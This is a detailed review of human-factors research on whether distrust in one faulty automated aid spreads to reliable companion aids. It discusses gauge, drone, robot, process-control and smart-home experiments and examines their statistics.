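Research on alarms has long dealt with the same problem. The "cry-wolf" effect, the subject of Bliss's (1993) dissertation *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, to alarms that have often been false. When the mistrust extends to a whole group of alarms, it is called collective mistrust, which closely resembles system-wide trust applied to signals. Alarms may be especially prone to it because they often sound alike. If eight gauges use the same tone, the operator hears the tone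 before knowing which gauge caused it, and may come to associate false alarms with the sound rather than with the gauge. A miss makes no sound, so it can't spread distrust to the other gauges in this way.

Cry-wolf effects concern what people do after an alarm, though, so on their own they explain why people comply less with alarms, but not why they would also start checking silent aids.

### When both errors are equally easy to notice

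If false alarms do more harm because people notice them more, the difference should shrink when misses are just as noticeable. Jackson, Sato and colleagues tested this in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (2026) by matching the two kinds of error for how noticeable they were. Their 68 participants monitored drones with the help of a collision-avoidance aid. Yamani, a co-author, described the conditions in a 2025 presentation on the study, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*. They were a perfect aid and three aids that were 70% reliable, one of them prone to false alarms and one to misses.

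Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts, and trust grew over the course of the experiment only among participants with the perfect aid. Behaviour differed more between the two error types. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone aid, so each error mainly reduced the response that Meyer's model links to it.

So the study does not show the asymmetry found with eight gauges, where false alarms harmed both compliance and reliance more than misses did. It does not contradict that finding either, because participants had only one aid and distrust could not spread to others. It is also compatible with Dixon and colleagues' result, because false alarms could lower reliance somewhat while misses lower it more. The study supports the idea that noticeability causes much of the difference. If so, distrust from false alarms and from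 misses should spread about equally in an eight-gauge experiment that matched the errors in the same way.

Yamani also reports that trust accounted statistically for the effect of errors on compliance, but not for their effect on reliance. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, had proposed that trust plays this role only when people face a clear choice about whether to depend on the aid and run some risk in doing so. Doing nothing while an aid is silent may not feel like a choice. If trust matters mainly for compliance, its spread from one aid to another should also appear mainly in how people respond to signals. The extra checking of silent aids in the eight-gauge experiment might then have another cause, such as interruptions from false alarms.

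All these experiments used aids that failed often, which makes effects easier to detect but may exaggerate them. Yamani describes error rates of about 30% as unrealistically high, and Dixon and colleagues' aids were wrong 40% of the time. An operator who hears one false alarm a month has little reason to conclude that the equipment in general makes mistakes, and may remember which gauge the alarm came from.

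## Experiments with several robots or drones

Robots and drones are separate machines, unlike gauges on one panel, so an operator might see each one as an individual with its own record. Ross tested this in the last experiment of the 2008 dissertation, before Keller and Rice published their work. Ross compared mixed pairs of advisers with uniform pairs and varied what participants believed the advisers were.

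### Ross's two video feeds

Ross recruited 330 people at the University of Central Florida, with an average age of 21, and lost one person's data to a technical failure. Participants spent ten minutes watching two video feeds, supposedly from uncrewed ground vehicles on a search-and-rescue mission. Each feed showed 60 clips, and for each clip participants decided whether they saw a terrorist, a civilian, a home-made bomb or nothing. An adviser next to each feed recommended an answer, which the participant could accept or replace before time ran out. A control group of 33 people worked without advisers, which leaves 296 for the comparisons below.

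The advisers were either 95% or 75% reliable, making 3 or 15 errors in 60 clips. Some participants had two good advisers, some two poor ones, and some one of each. Ross did not tell them the reliabilities, and the advisers in the practice session made no errors, so everyone began with a good impression of them.

Ross told a third of the participants that their advisers were two students who had done the study earlier, and showed them composite photographs of a man and a woman. Another third had two wheeled robots of the same type, and the rest had two robots that differed in colour and shape. Combined with the three kinds of pair, this made nine groups of about 33 people. At the end, participants rated their trust in each adviser on a nine-point scale. Ross also recorded how often their answers matched each adviser's.

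In the mixed pairs, participants told the advisers apart. On average, they rated the 95% adviser 6.84 and the 75% adviser about 6.0. They agreed with the 95% adviser on 83% of clips and with the 75% adviser on 77%. The gap in ratings rules out the strong form of system-wide trust.

The partial form is harder to judge because the trust and agreement measures differ on which adviser was affected. Average trust in the 95% adviser was 7.07 in uniform pairs and 6.84 in mixed pairs, which was not a significant difference (p = .15). Average trust in the 75% adviser was higher in mixed pairs, at 6.03 compared with 5.59 in uniform pairs (p = .04). Participants agreed with the 95% adviser on 85% of clips in uniform pairs and 83% in mixed pairs, a difference that was just significant, while agreement with the 75% adviser hardly changed.

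Two percentage points is about one clip in 60. Even in uniform pairs, participants disagreed with the 95% adviser on about nine clips, although it was wrong on only three, so they rejected at least six correct recommendations. The poor companion added about one disagreement to the nine or so that occurred without it.

Ross suggests the measures may differ because participants gave their ratings once, from memory, but decided whether to agree on each clip separately. Someone who has just seen the poor adviser make a mistake may hesitate over the good one's next recommendation, but forget that hesitation when filling in the questionnaire. Ross also speculates that people are more cautious in what they do than in what they say.

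Trust and agreement did correlate moderately across participants (.37). Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a correlation of that size in their study of 17 aviators. Reported workload did not differ between the uniform and mixed pairs, so extra work is less likely to have caused the drop in agreement.

### What the ratings imply for the weighting formula

Ross's ratings can go into the weighting formula from the start of the report. The uniform pairs show the trust that each adviser's own record earns, 7.07 and 5.59. Their average is 6.33, which is 0.74 points from either rating. In the mixed pairs the good adviser lost 0.23 points and the poor one gained 0.44, so

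*w* = 0.23 / 0.74 ≈ 0.3 for the good adviser, and *w* = 0.44 / 0.74 ≈ 0.6 for the poor one.

The formula has only one *w*, so it can't fit both shifts exactly. The best compromise is about 0.45.

These numbers are only an illustration. The published standard deviations imply that the true change in the good adviser's rating could be between a loss of about 0.7 points and a gain of 0.2, which puts *w* between roughly −0.3 and 0.9. The range for the poor adviser is just as wide, so the two estimates are compatible with each other, and each is compatible with no effect. The calculation also assumes that the steps on the nine-point scale are equal. If agreement rates are used instead of ratings, *w* is roughly a half for the good adviser and zero for the poor one, which reverses the order.

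Averaging over all the participants also hides a large difference between the kinds of adviser.

### People, like robots and unlike robots

Ross predicted that one robot's errors would most affect trust in another robot of the same type, because participants could assume that the two ran similar software. The effect would be smaller between robots of different types, and smallest between two people, because one person's mistakes are little evidence about another's competence.

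The table gives the average trust ratings. The effect size is the difference between the mixed and uniform pairs in standard deviations, and a minus sign means trust was lower in the mixed pair.

| Advisers | 95% adviser, uniform | 95% adviser, mixed | Effect size | 75% adviser, uniform | 75% adviser, mixed | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 6.65 | 7.21 | +0.35 | 5.40 | 6.30 | +0.59 |
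| Two unlike robots | 7.34 | 6.64 | −0.53 | 5.71 | 6.15 | +0.23 |
| Two like robots | 7.21 | 6.63 | −0.37 | 5.63 | 5.67 | about 0 |
| All advisers | 7.07 | 6.84 | −0.15 | 5.59 | 6.03 | +0.24 |

Ross ranked the advisers by averaging the absolute values of the two effect sizes in each row. Bias was largest for human advisers (0.47), followed by unlike robots (0.38) and like robots (0.19), the opposite of the predicted order. But this average counts rises and falls in trust equally as bias. If distrust spreads, trust in the 95% adviser should fall. It fell for both kinds of robot and rose for human advisers.

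The pull-down was clearest when the two robots looked different. The good robot's rating fell from 7.34 to 6.64 (p = .036), and participants with a mixed pair no longer rated it significantly above the poor one. The gap between good and poor robots was 1.63 points in uniform pairs but 0.49 in mixed pairs. An operator who sees so little difference could keep using the worse robot. When the robots looked alike, the good one's rating fell almost as much (0.58 points against 0.70), though this drop was not significant. With 33 people in a group, the experiment can't show that the two drops differ, but making the robots look different did not protect the good one. Differences between drones also had no effect on the fighter pilots in the experiment that PsyPost describes, although those pilots showed no significant pull-down.

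The "All advisers" row therefore understates the loss for robots. Averaged over the two kinds of robot, the good robot lost about 0.64 points in mixed pairs, with a standard error of about 0.25, which would be significant on its own. Human advisers moved in the other direction, which cancelled much of this loss in the combined row. However, these results prompted the split between robots and human advisers, so a new sample would have to confirm the difference.

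The rise in trust in human advisers is hard to interpret. A contrast effect, which would require a negative weight in the formula, could explain why a good adviser gained trust beside a poor one, but not why the poor adviser gained trust too. The group with two 95% human advisers rated them only 6.65, well below the 7.2 to 7.3 that good robots received, so some of the rise may come from one group of 33 that happened to give low ratings. Some participants also remarked that the two composite faces looked alike, which may have weakened their belief in the advisers.

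Participants did not act on this extra trust. They agreed with the good human adviser less in mixed pairs than in uniform ones, and the effect size (−0.32) was close to that for like robots (−0.31) and slightly larger than that for unlike robots (−0.21). Participants' beliefs about the advisers therefore changed their ratings but had little visible effect on how often they followed the advice.

### How far to trust the significance tests

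Many of Ross's tests were one-tailed, which means that they count only differences in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. The 75% adviser's gain from being paired with a good adviser had p = .04 on a one-tailed test, but would have about .09 on the usual two-tailed test. For the good human adviser, Ross switched to a two-tailed test because the means had gone against the prediction. Switching after seeing the results defeats the purpose of a one-tailed test, because differences in the unpredicted direction can then count too.

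Ross made 17 comparisons between mixed and uniform pairs, over ratings and agreement rates, and reported five as significant. Three of these remain significant on two-tailed tests: the pull-down for unlike robots, the gain for the poor human adviser, and the overall drop in agreement with the 95% adviser. If no adviser had affected any other, about one of the 17 would have been significant by chance. None of the three would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

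The individual groups are too small for a firm conclusion, since an experiment needs about 115 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.37, the size of the pull-down for similar robots. Ross's experiment is best read as evidence of a modest pull-down among robots, with too little data to show how much similarity matters.

### What participants did after an adviser's error

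Ross also measured how often participants agreed with the adviser on the clip just after an error. The adviser was always correct on that clip, so the agreement rate shows how much the error had reduced their trust. Participants agreed 95% of the time after a miss but only 80% after a false alarm. The eight-gauge experiment, in which false alarms spread distrust further than misses did, came from a different laboratory. Ross's result concerns trust in the adviser that made the error, however, so it doesn't show that false alarms do more harm to trust in a neighbouring adviser.

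The more obvious the error, the less participants agreed with the advice on the next clip. Ross compared errors on easy, moderate and difficult clips, using only the 75% advisers because a programming mistake had left the 95% advisers without errors on the difficult clips. As Ross acknowledges, participants may not have noticed errors on clips they found difficult themselves. Contrary to Ross's prediction, they punished human advisers more than robots for obvious errors. Ross suggests that participants saw a person's silly mistake as carelessness and a robot's as a glitch.

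### Four drones with known records

Ross wondered what would happen with three or more agents. Pull-down might shrink because the good agents dilute the bad one's effect, or grow because people can't keep track of so many records. *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Walliser, de Visser and Shaw, 2016) used four simulated drones but did not vary the number. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a final report to the US Air Force, almost certainly describes the same experiment in more detail, so the two count as one result.

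The drones flew to targets without help, photographed vehicles there and labelled each one "enemy" or "friendly". Participants could accept each label at once or look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. Shaw reports data from 161 students in four groups. Two groups worked with four perfectly accurate drones, and the other two worked with three perfectly accurate drones and one that was 70% accurate. In each pair, one group received information about each drone's accuracy before starting and feedback after every response, while the other group received neither.

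This design includes a uniform set and also tests whether students distrust the drones because they don't know how reliable they are. In the groups with a faulty drone, the informed students knew that three of their drones were always right, and the feedback kept confirming it.

Students who had a faulty drone and no information rated their trust in all four drones about the same, and checked photographs from each about equally often. This fits the strong form of system-wide trust, but the students may not have known which drone was faulty. They could find out only by opening photographs and remembering which drone had mislabelled which vehicle.

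The informed students did tell the drones apart, and their ratings matched the drones' actual accuracy better. Shaw concludes that information moved them towards component-specific trust. But Walliser and colleagues report that when one drone was inaccurate, informed participants still rated the others as less trustworthy, even though those were always correct. They were also less accurate overall, more likely to check a label and slower when they checked. These comparisons are presumably with informed students whose four drones were all perfect.

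The ratings are the best evidence that distrust spread. A contrast effect would have raised the good drones' ratings, so it can't explain why they fell. The other three results are less clear, because a faulty drone causes them directly, even if distrust doesn't spread. A student who accepts every label is right 100% of the time with four perfect drones and 92.5% of the time when one is 70% accurate. A student who checks only the faulty drone will also check more labels than one who has no faulty drone. To show that distrust had spread, one would need the number of checks on the three perfect drones alone.

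Information had a different effect with drones than with gauges. Geels and colleagues found that it improved overall performance with gauges, but participants still treated their aids largely alike. In the drone experiment, it made participants' ratings of the drones differ more but improved performance only slightly. This may be partly because Geels and colleagues measured agreement rather than ratings. The photographs may matter too. If a student can usually identify a vehicle in 2.5 seconds, checking a perfect drone wastes time but seldom leads to a wrong answer, so accuracy will barely reflect how well placed the student's trust is.

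It is unclear why people who had been told a drone was perfect still trusted it less because of its companion. They may not have believed the stated reliability, even with feedback, or they may have expected that whatever was wrong with one drone would eventually affect the others. Because the experiment combined advance information with feedback, it can't show which of them helped students tell the drones apart. In *Exploring system wide trust prevalence and mitigation strategies with multiple autonomous agents*, Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2023) returned to the question of how to reduce the effect.

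### A 2026 test with two drones and another task

Jackson's (2026) master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, restored the second task that Rice and Geels had removed. Participants monitored two drones flying to goal locations and also managed an automated collision-avoidance aid. Jackson varied drone reliability (60% or 90%) and the type of error (false alarms or misses). Participants trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other drone had low reliability, and Jackson concludes that they followed a system-wide strategy.

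Jackson's participants also used the perfect drone less, which adds a behavioural result to the lower ratings that Walliser and colleagues found. Jackson's supervisor, Yamani, also co-authored the study that matched false alarms and misses for how noticeable they were, so the thesis comes from a different group from the gauge and four-drone studies. That makes it a more useful replication than another gauge study from Rice's group would be.

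If the experiment compared a perfect drone beside a 60% reliable one with a perfect drone beside a 90% reliable one, the measured difference understates the full loss of trust, because the 90% drone's errors also lower trust in its companion. Under the weighting formula, and with trust in proportion to reliability, the 60% drone would lower trust in the perfect drone by 20*w* points and the 90% drone by 5*w*. The experiment would then detect only the 15*w* difference, three-quarters of what it would find if the baseline were a pair of perfect drones. Workload could bias the result in the other direction, since the 60% drone's extra errors may have changed how participants used the perfect drone.

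### Swarms, where nobody rates the individual robot

In a robot swarm, each robot adjusts its behaviour to that of its nearest neighbours, and the operator interacts with the group as a whole. In *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024) showed online participants swarms with varying numbers of degraded robots. The more degraded robots a swarm contained, the less participants intended to rely on it, even after the researchers controlled for how many targets the swarm found. Participants also judged swarms with more degraded robots to be worse at staying together, avoiding obstacles, and searching efficiently.

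Capiola and colleagues take this as support for system-wide trust. Given the statistical control, trust fell by more than the swarm's results justified. But this differs from pull-down, because participants judged only the whole swarm, and the results can't show whether they trusted the healthy robots less. Someone who thinks that the broken robots are useless and the rest are fine would also expect less from the swarm, and might reasonably worry about its future performance even if it has found enough targets so far. The study also measured participants' intention to rely on the swarm, which may differ from actual use.

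### Where people look when three displays differ

Researchers can use ratings to measure what people think of each aid and eye tracking to measure which aids they monitor. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 participants monitored three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Each participant had to catch the automation's failures under both low and high workload.

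Participants looked at the three displays about equally throughout the experiment, and a display's reliability had little effect on how well they caught failures. They were worse at catching failures under high workload. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that system-wide trust is the "default position" of someone who monitors several automated displays.

Participants divided their looks about equally among the three displays, although the least reliable one made 60% of the errors. If each display makes 100 judgements, the three produce 30, 15 and 5 errors. A participant who knew this and wanted to catch as many failures as possible would have watched the least reliable display more. If participants had trusted the 95% display more than the others, they would also have watched it less and missed more of its failures, but neither happened.

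However, this result may not reflect trust. Participants may have looked at the three displays equally because they scanned them in a fixed rotation, as people often do with instruments, or because they hadn't yet worked out which was worst. All three displays also differed for every participant, so there was no uniform set for comparison, and the experiment can't show that the 70% display lowered trust in the 95% one. It does show that participants failed to differentiate between the displays, as the strong form of system-wide trust predicts, but ignorance or habit could also explain this.

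Participants may well not have known how much the displays differed in reliability, because they overlooked many of the errors. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. To illustrate with invented rates, if people overlook 20% of false alarms and 50% of misses, and each display makes both errors equally often, they will notice about 20, 10 and 3 errors in 100 judgements. The displays will then seem about 80%, 90% and 97% reliable. A real difference of 25 points between the best and worst displays will seem like about 17, and participants will have fewer errors from which to learn it.

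Failures are even easier to overlook when they are rare. *Near-Perfect Automation* describes a 40-minute task in which 73 people monitored three search feeds whose only errors were one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. If the miss had been the only failure, about two-thirds of participants would have finished the session without identifying an error in any of the feeds.

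## When distrust stays with the faulty aid

In most of the gauge and drone experiments, one faulty aid somewhat lowered trust in the others. In older experiments on industrial process control, people distrusted only the part that failed.

In papers from 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray studied people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could control each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action, while the other two performed perfectly. According to Lopez and colleagues, trust in the faulty subsystem changed without affecting trust in the reliable ones.

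### What operators did in the process-control plants

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation that Moray supervised, describes four experiments with a plant of this kind. Both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. Lee also used a time-series model, which predicts behaviour partly from what came before. It explained between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much operators used the three controllers, based on their trust in the controllers, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases for or against automation.

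This is a much closer link between trust and use than Ranes and colleagues found among Army aviators. But part of that link comes from the bias terms, which matched the operators' general attitudes to automation and give little information about any particular controller. Lee's operators also monitored a controller more often when they distrusted it, whereas participants in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment looked at good and bad displays about equally.

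In two more process-control experiments, reported in 1996, Muir and Moray found that operators who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component of the same system. Any sign of incompetence lowered the operators' trust, even one that had no effect on the system's overall performance, so they had not simply overlooked or forgiven the fault.

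Suppose a pump controller both sets and displays the flow rate. On this pattern, an operator who catches it setting the wrong rate would also doubt the display but would still trust the heater controller.

This could reconcile the plant experiments with the gauge experiments. People may see four aids that diagnose four similar gauges as one diagnostic system with four functions, while a pump and a heater are plainly different machines. People in both kinds of experiment could then have followed the same rule, distrusting all of what they saw as one device.

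*The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) also used simulated process control, in two experiments that compared automation with human partners. Trust affected how people allocated tasks in much the same way for both, but the link was weaker with human partners, where decisions also depended on how trustworthy people thought the partner considered them. Lopez and colleagues count this study among the few that found component-specific trust, but that finding was a by-product of a study mainly about how trust in a machine differs from trust in a person.

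### How a plant differs from a panel of gauges

An operator who stops trusting one plant controller can switch it to manual, take over its job, and leave the others running. The operator can then see from the switch which controller is faulty. A gauge aid only gives a diagnosis, and the operator has to decide each time whether to believe it. A participant watching four gauges has no switch to look at and must remember which aid was wrong.

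The plant operators also had more time with the equipment. Lopez and colleagues identify only three studies of trust in several components that ran over multiple days and sessions, two by Lee and Moray and one by Lewandowsky and colleagues. In most of the others, people used the equipment for about an hour or less.

The studies also used different measures. Lee collected trust ratings, while Geels and colleagues counted how often people agreed with each gauge's aid. Ross's mixed pairs showed that the two measures can produce different results for the same aid.

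A finding that trust in one controller changes independently is stronger evidence against the strong form of system-wide trust than against a small pull-down. Under the weighting formula, if the faulty one of three controllers earns 40 points less trust than the others and *w* is 0.3, each good controller loses only 0.3 × 40 / 3 = 4 points. Ordinary trial-to-trial variation in ratings could easily hide a loss that small.

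### Making the aids look different

If people treat aids as one device because the aids look alike, changing their appearance should reduce the pull-down. According to Gestalt psychology, people tend to see things that are similar or close together as a group. Bean, Rice and Keller (2011), in *The effect of Gestalt psychology on the system-wide trust strategy in automation*, applied this idea to a flight-simulation task in which the subsystems differed in reliability and participants also had a secondary task. Lopez and colleagues report that participants adopted system-wide trust and, as a result, performed worse with all the subsystems, including the reliable ones. They do not mention any way of grouping the aids that prevented this.

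Kluck, Kohn and colleagues (2018), in *Stereotypical of Us to Stereotype Them*, used drones to test the effect of appearance on system-wide trust. As Lopez and colleagues describe the experiment, participants identified targets with the help of four drones. For half of the participants the drones looked alike, and for the other half they differed in colour, wing shape and size. Trust was system-wide in both groups, as measured by trust ratings and by compliance. Lopez and colleagues think that participants probably noticed the differences but still considered each aircraft "just another UAV".

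Ross had found much the same with ground robots. People trusted a good robot less alongside a poor one, even when the two looked different.

Kluck and colleagues drew on the psychologist Donald Campbell's work on what makes several people count as a single entity. The title of Campbell's paper lists similarity and common fate as signs of this. Things share a common fate when the same events happen to all of them. Painting four drones differently makes them less similar, but they still do the same job on the same mission, so people who group things by what they do have no reason to separate the drones.

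Shaw, a co-author of the Kluck study, writes in the final report to the Air Force that a set of different drones may encourage component-specific trust, but that this may be the more accurate strategy only if the drones' functions really differ. In Shaw's own four-drone experiment, an "automated target recognition" system labelled the vehicles in the photographs. Participants could reasonably have assumed that all four drones shared one program, even if the drones had different colours and wings.

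In *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, Mator and Piper planned a test with different types of drones. They recruited 16 experienced fighter pilots to fly with four drones in a cockpit simulator. In some scenarios all four drones belonged to one platform, and in others two came from each of two platforms, "SNAKE" and "LION". Each pilot flew two scenarios without errors and four in which one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. At the end of each scenario the pilot chose one drone to strike a valuable ground target, which provided a behavioural measure of trust alongside the ratings.

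PsyPost's article on fighter pilots almost certainly describes the completed experiment, which found no significant drop in trust in the other drones and no effect of mixing drone types. But an experiment with 16 people, each serving as their own control, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger. The error was also mild, since a drone that falls behind and catches up again gives a pilot little reason to doubt that the other drones can hit a target. If the faulty drone barely lowered trust in the others, mixing drone types could have made little difference.

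### One voice or four in a smart home

Lopez and colleagues tried a stronger cue than appearance, giving each aid its own name and voice. This is an example of what they call humanness design, meaning features that help a machine connect and communicate with its user. The idea rests on a 1994 finding by Nass, Steuer and Tauber that people can tell several voices apart as separate speakers even when one device produces them all.

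In the simulated smart home, each trial gave students a light level to set in each of the four rooms. They could set a room themselves with a slider or delegate it to an assistant, with no time limit and no penalty for mistakes. After each delegated job, the assistant named the room and said aloud whether it had succeeded. One group of 41 students had the same assistant for every room, and the other 41 had a different assistant in each. All the assistants had female voices.

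The table shows average trust, on a scale from 0 to 100, and use, the share of trials on which students delegated the room. "Before" covers the 12 trials on which every room worked perfectly, and "after" covers the 48 trials on which the living room was 60% reliable.

| | One voice, before | One voice, after | Four voices, before | Four voices, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living room (faulty) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
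| Trust in the bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Trust in the kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Trust in the dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |
| Use of the living room | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Use of the other three rooms, average | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

Students with four voices significantly lost trust only in the living room, as Lopez and colleagues had predicted. Students with one voice also lost trust in the living room, but they gained trust in the three rooms that still worked.

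Lopez and colleagues interpret this gain as system-wide trust, but distrust did not spread to the good rooms. Those rooms gained about 20 points each, which is the opposite of pull-down. An operator who responded to a faulty drone in this way would check the good drones less.

The result also conflicts with the pattern Muir and Moray found. One assistant with four rooms is much like one component with four functions, so a failure in the living room should have lowered trust in the assistant in the bedroom.

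#### Was the rise in trust just better calibration?

Lopez and colleagues concede that students with one voice may simply have been learning how reliable the good rooms were, and the figures on use make this more plausible. Students delegated each room on about a third of the first 12 trials, so they based their first rating of a room on about four jobs by the assistant. During the next 48 trials, students with one voice delegated each good room about 24 times on average and never saw it fail, so a rise in their trust is to be expected.

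The four-voice group is harder to explain by calibration. These students delegated each good room about 17 times in the second block, also without a failure, and still rated those rooms at about 42. Lopez and colleagues reject calibration as the main explanation because it doesn't account for ratings of the good rooms changing just as the living room got worse. That timing is weak evidence against calibration, since every student was gaining experience while the living room got worse.

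The assistant's honesty may also have helped. It announced each failure in the living room, and a speaker who admits failures is more believable when reporting successes elsewhere. With four voices, the three good assistants never had a failure to admit, so their reports of success may have been less convincing. The experiment can't test this, because every assistant reported accurately.

Lopez and colleagues also suggest that human-like aids may produce gains in trust where machine-like ones produce losses. They cite Ross, who found that a good human adviser gained trust beside a poor one. However, Ross's advisers were two separate people. If students were comparing human-like characters, the gain should have appeared with four voices, which gave them several to compare.

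#### Did the four voices keep distrust in one room?

With four voices, trust in the three good rooms fell by about 3 points on average, which was not significant. This doesn't show that distrust stayed in the living room, because the weighting formula predicts only a small loss for each good aid in a set of four. Given the 18-point gap between the students' trust in the good rooms and in the living room, a 3-point drop corresponds to a *w* of about 0.4, close to the compromise value of 0.45 from Ross's ratings.

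The ratings varied too much to distinguish a *w* of 0.4 from zero. If each student's before and after ratings correlated at about 0.5, the true change in the good rooms could have been anywhere from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 9. The four-voice result is therefore consistent with both purely component-specific trust and a fair amount of averaging.

The four voices didn't help students tell good rooms from bad either. After the failures, students with one voice rated the good rooms 44 points above the living room. The difference was 18 points for students with four voices, mainly because they never came to trust the good rooms. The one-voice students therefore showed better resolution.

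#### Use of the automation

Lopez and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of voices on how much students used the automation. Across both groups, students delegated the living room less and the other rooms more after the living room's automation became unreliable. They conclude that both groups had similar exposure to the automation, so exposure can't explain the difference in trust.

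The averages suggest otherwise, because the increase in use of the good rooms came entirely from the one-voice group, which went from 34% to 51%, while the four-voice group stayed at about 35%. After the failures, the groups differed by about 16 percentage points, roughly twice the standard error calculated from the published standard deviations. Lopez and colleagues report a significance test of whether the pattern over all four rooms and both blocks differed between the groups, which doesn't test this comparison specifically.

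This comparison was chosen after seeing the averages, so a new experiment would have to confirm it. Still, we can't conclude that the voices had no effect on behaviour. Students with one voice may have delegated more because they trusted the assistant more, or they may have trusted it more because they had delegated more and seen it succeed.

### Do time, freedom and low workload keep distrust local?

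In their review *Does One Bad Machine Spoil the Bunch?*, Lopez and Pak (2020) examined why system-wide trust was so common. According to the 2022 paper, they noted that studies finding system-wide trust tended to give people little choice in how to use the automation, and that most studies recruited undergraduates with minimal experience of the system. The 2022 paper develops these observations into conjectures about when people keep their trust component-specific.

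#### Longer exposure

All three multi-day studies found component-specific trust, which suggests that longer exposure produces it. But all three were process-control studies, so the task could explain the result instead. Nobody had run the gauge task over several days, or compared one session in the plant with ten.

Some findings fit the conjecture poorly. With a few exceptions, Muir and Moray's operators changed their trust very little with experience, which suggests that trust can settle early. And if the four-voice students really did limit their distrust to one room, they did so in under an hour, so long exposure is not essential.

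More time with the aids should help only if operators learn how reliable each one is. An operator who uses a miss-prone aid for weeks without learning of its misses has no better idea of its reliability. The smart-home students faced a similar problem because they had to use an assistant to find out how good it was. The less they trusted a room's assistant, the less often they delegated to it and the less they learned about it.

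The fighter pilots had long experience of flying but not of these particular drones. They may know from their work that a fault in one aircraft is weak evidence of a fault in the next, but that is different from having a long record of each drone's performance.

#### Freedom to do the job by hand

Lopez and colleagues use the term "decisional freedom" for people's flexibility in deciding how to use an automated system. They note that participants in studies that found system-wide trust often faced time limits, a difficult main task or a second task. These conditions raise workload and can make people feel that they can keep up only by relying completely on the automation. The smart-home students faced none of these conditions. They rated their confidence in doing the task without help at over 90 out of 100 and delegated fewer than half of the jobs.

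Complete reliance on every aid explains only part of the pattern. It explains why people agree equally often with good and faulty aids, but not pull-down, in which people follow a good aid less because its companion is faulty. With eight gauges, for example, one faulty aid lowered people's dependence on the seven perfect ones.

Participants in the experiments that found pull-down also had some freedom. Keller and Rice's participants could ignore an aid's diagnosis, and Shaw's students could accept a label or open the photograph. But neither group could take one aid out of service for good, as a plant operator can by switching a controller to manual.

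Lopez and colleagues suggest that tasks with little freedom allow only system-wide trust, while tasks with a lot of freedom allow either system-wide or component-specific trust. This conjecture is hard to refute because any result from a task with a lot of freedom is consistent with it. Only a clear case of component-specific trust under time pressure would count against it. The fighter pilots come closest, since they had 20 seconds to report an error before a controller told them about it by radio, but a null result from 16 pilots isn't clear evidence of component-specific trust.

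#### Low workload

Of the three, workload has been tested most directly, and the results don't favour it. Rice and Geels removed the tracking task and still found the system-wide pattern, while Foroughi and colleagues' participants divided their looks about equally under both low and high workload. It also isn't obvious that running a plant with three subsystems is easier than watching four gauges. Workload may still affect the size of pull-down, but a light load evidently isn't enough to prevent it.

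### What remains untested

Testing the effect of exposure requires an experiment that keeps the task the same and varies only the exposure time. One group could monitor a mixed set of gauges over ten sessions while another monitors a uniform set, and both could rate their trust in each aid separately after every session. If exposure protects trust in the good aids, the gap between the two groups' ratings of those aids should shrink over the sessions. Lopez and colleagues describe exposure as untested and call for research that follows trust over time.

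To test whether being free to stop using a suspect aid matters, an experimenter could let some participants switch it off permanently and require others to deal with its diagnoses throughout, giving both groups the same time limits. This would separate the effect of the choice from the effect of the lighter workload that usually comes with it.

The smart-home study still needs a control group in which all four rooms work perfectly throughout. Lopez and colleagues propose something close to this, a long period of constant reliability. A longer first block would also help. Because the first block contained no errors, the experiment doesn't show what happens when an aid is unreliable from the start. Lopez and colleagues chose this order because early errors damage trust more than later ones.

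Nobody has yet separated the effect of how aids look from the effect of what they do. Kluck and colleagues changed the drones' appearance but kept their job the same. The plant's subsystems did different jobs, but they also differed from the drones and gauges in many other ways. An informative experiment would vary appearance and job independently. If only a difference in jobs keeps distrust with the faulty aid, repainting search drones that all look for vehicles would do little to stop an operator's distrust of the northern drone from spreading to the others.

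## Spread to unrelated devices and to people

Most of the experiments so far used aids that did the same job, such as four gauges or four search drones. Researchers have mostly used written scenarios to test whether distrust also spreads between unrelated devices, such as an autopilot and a seat-back video screen on the same aircraft, or from devices to people.

### What a written scenario can show

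In a scenario study, participants read about a failure and then rate their trust in several devices, including some that the text never mentions. A control group reads the same text without the failure. The ratings are only expectations, because participants never see the other devices work. Unlike someone who distrusts a perfect aid in a gauge experiment, an airline passenger who knows nothing about the landing gear isn't neglecting a good record.

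The method is inexpensive, and every participant learns of the failure, so a missing effect can't be due to participants overlooking the error. But it doesn't measure behaviour, because participants never have to decide whether to check a device or do without it. Ranes and colleagues detected no link between trust ratings and use, even among aviators who had just worked with the automation.

Winter, Rice and Reid (2014), in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. In one group's scenario, an alarm went off, oxygen masks fell, and the pilot explained that the automation behind the masks had failed and there was no emergency. Everyone then rated, from −3 to +3, their trust in the automation that operates the masks, the autopilot, the flaps, the landing gear and the seat video monitor.

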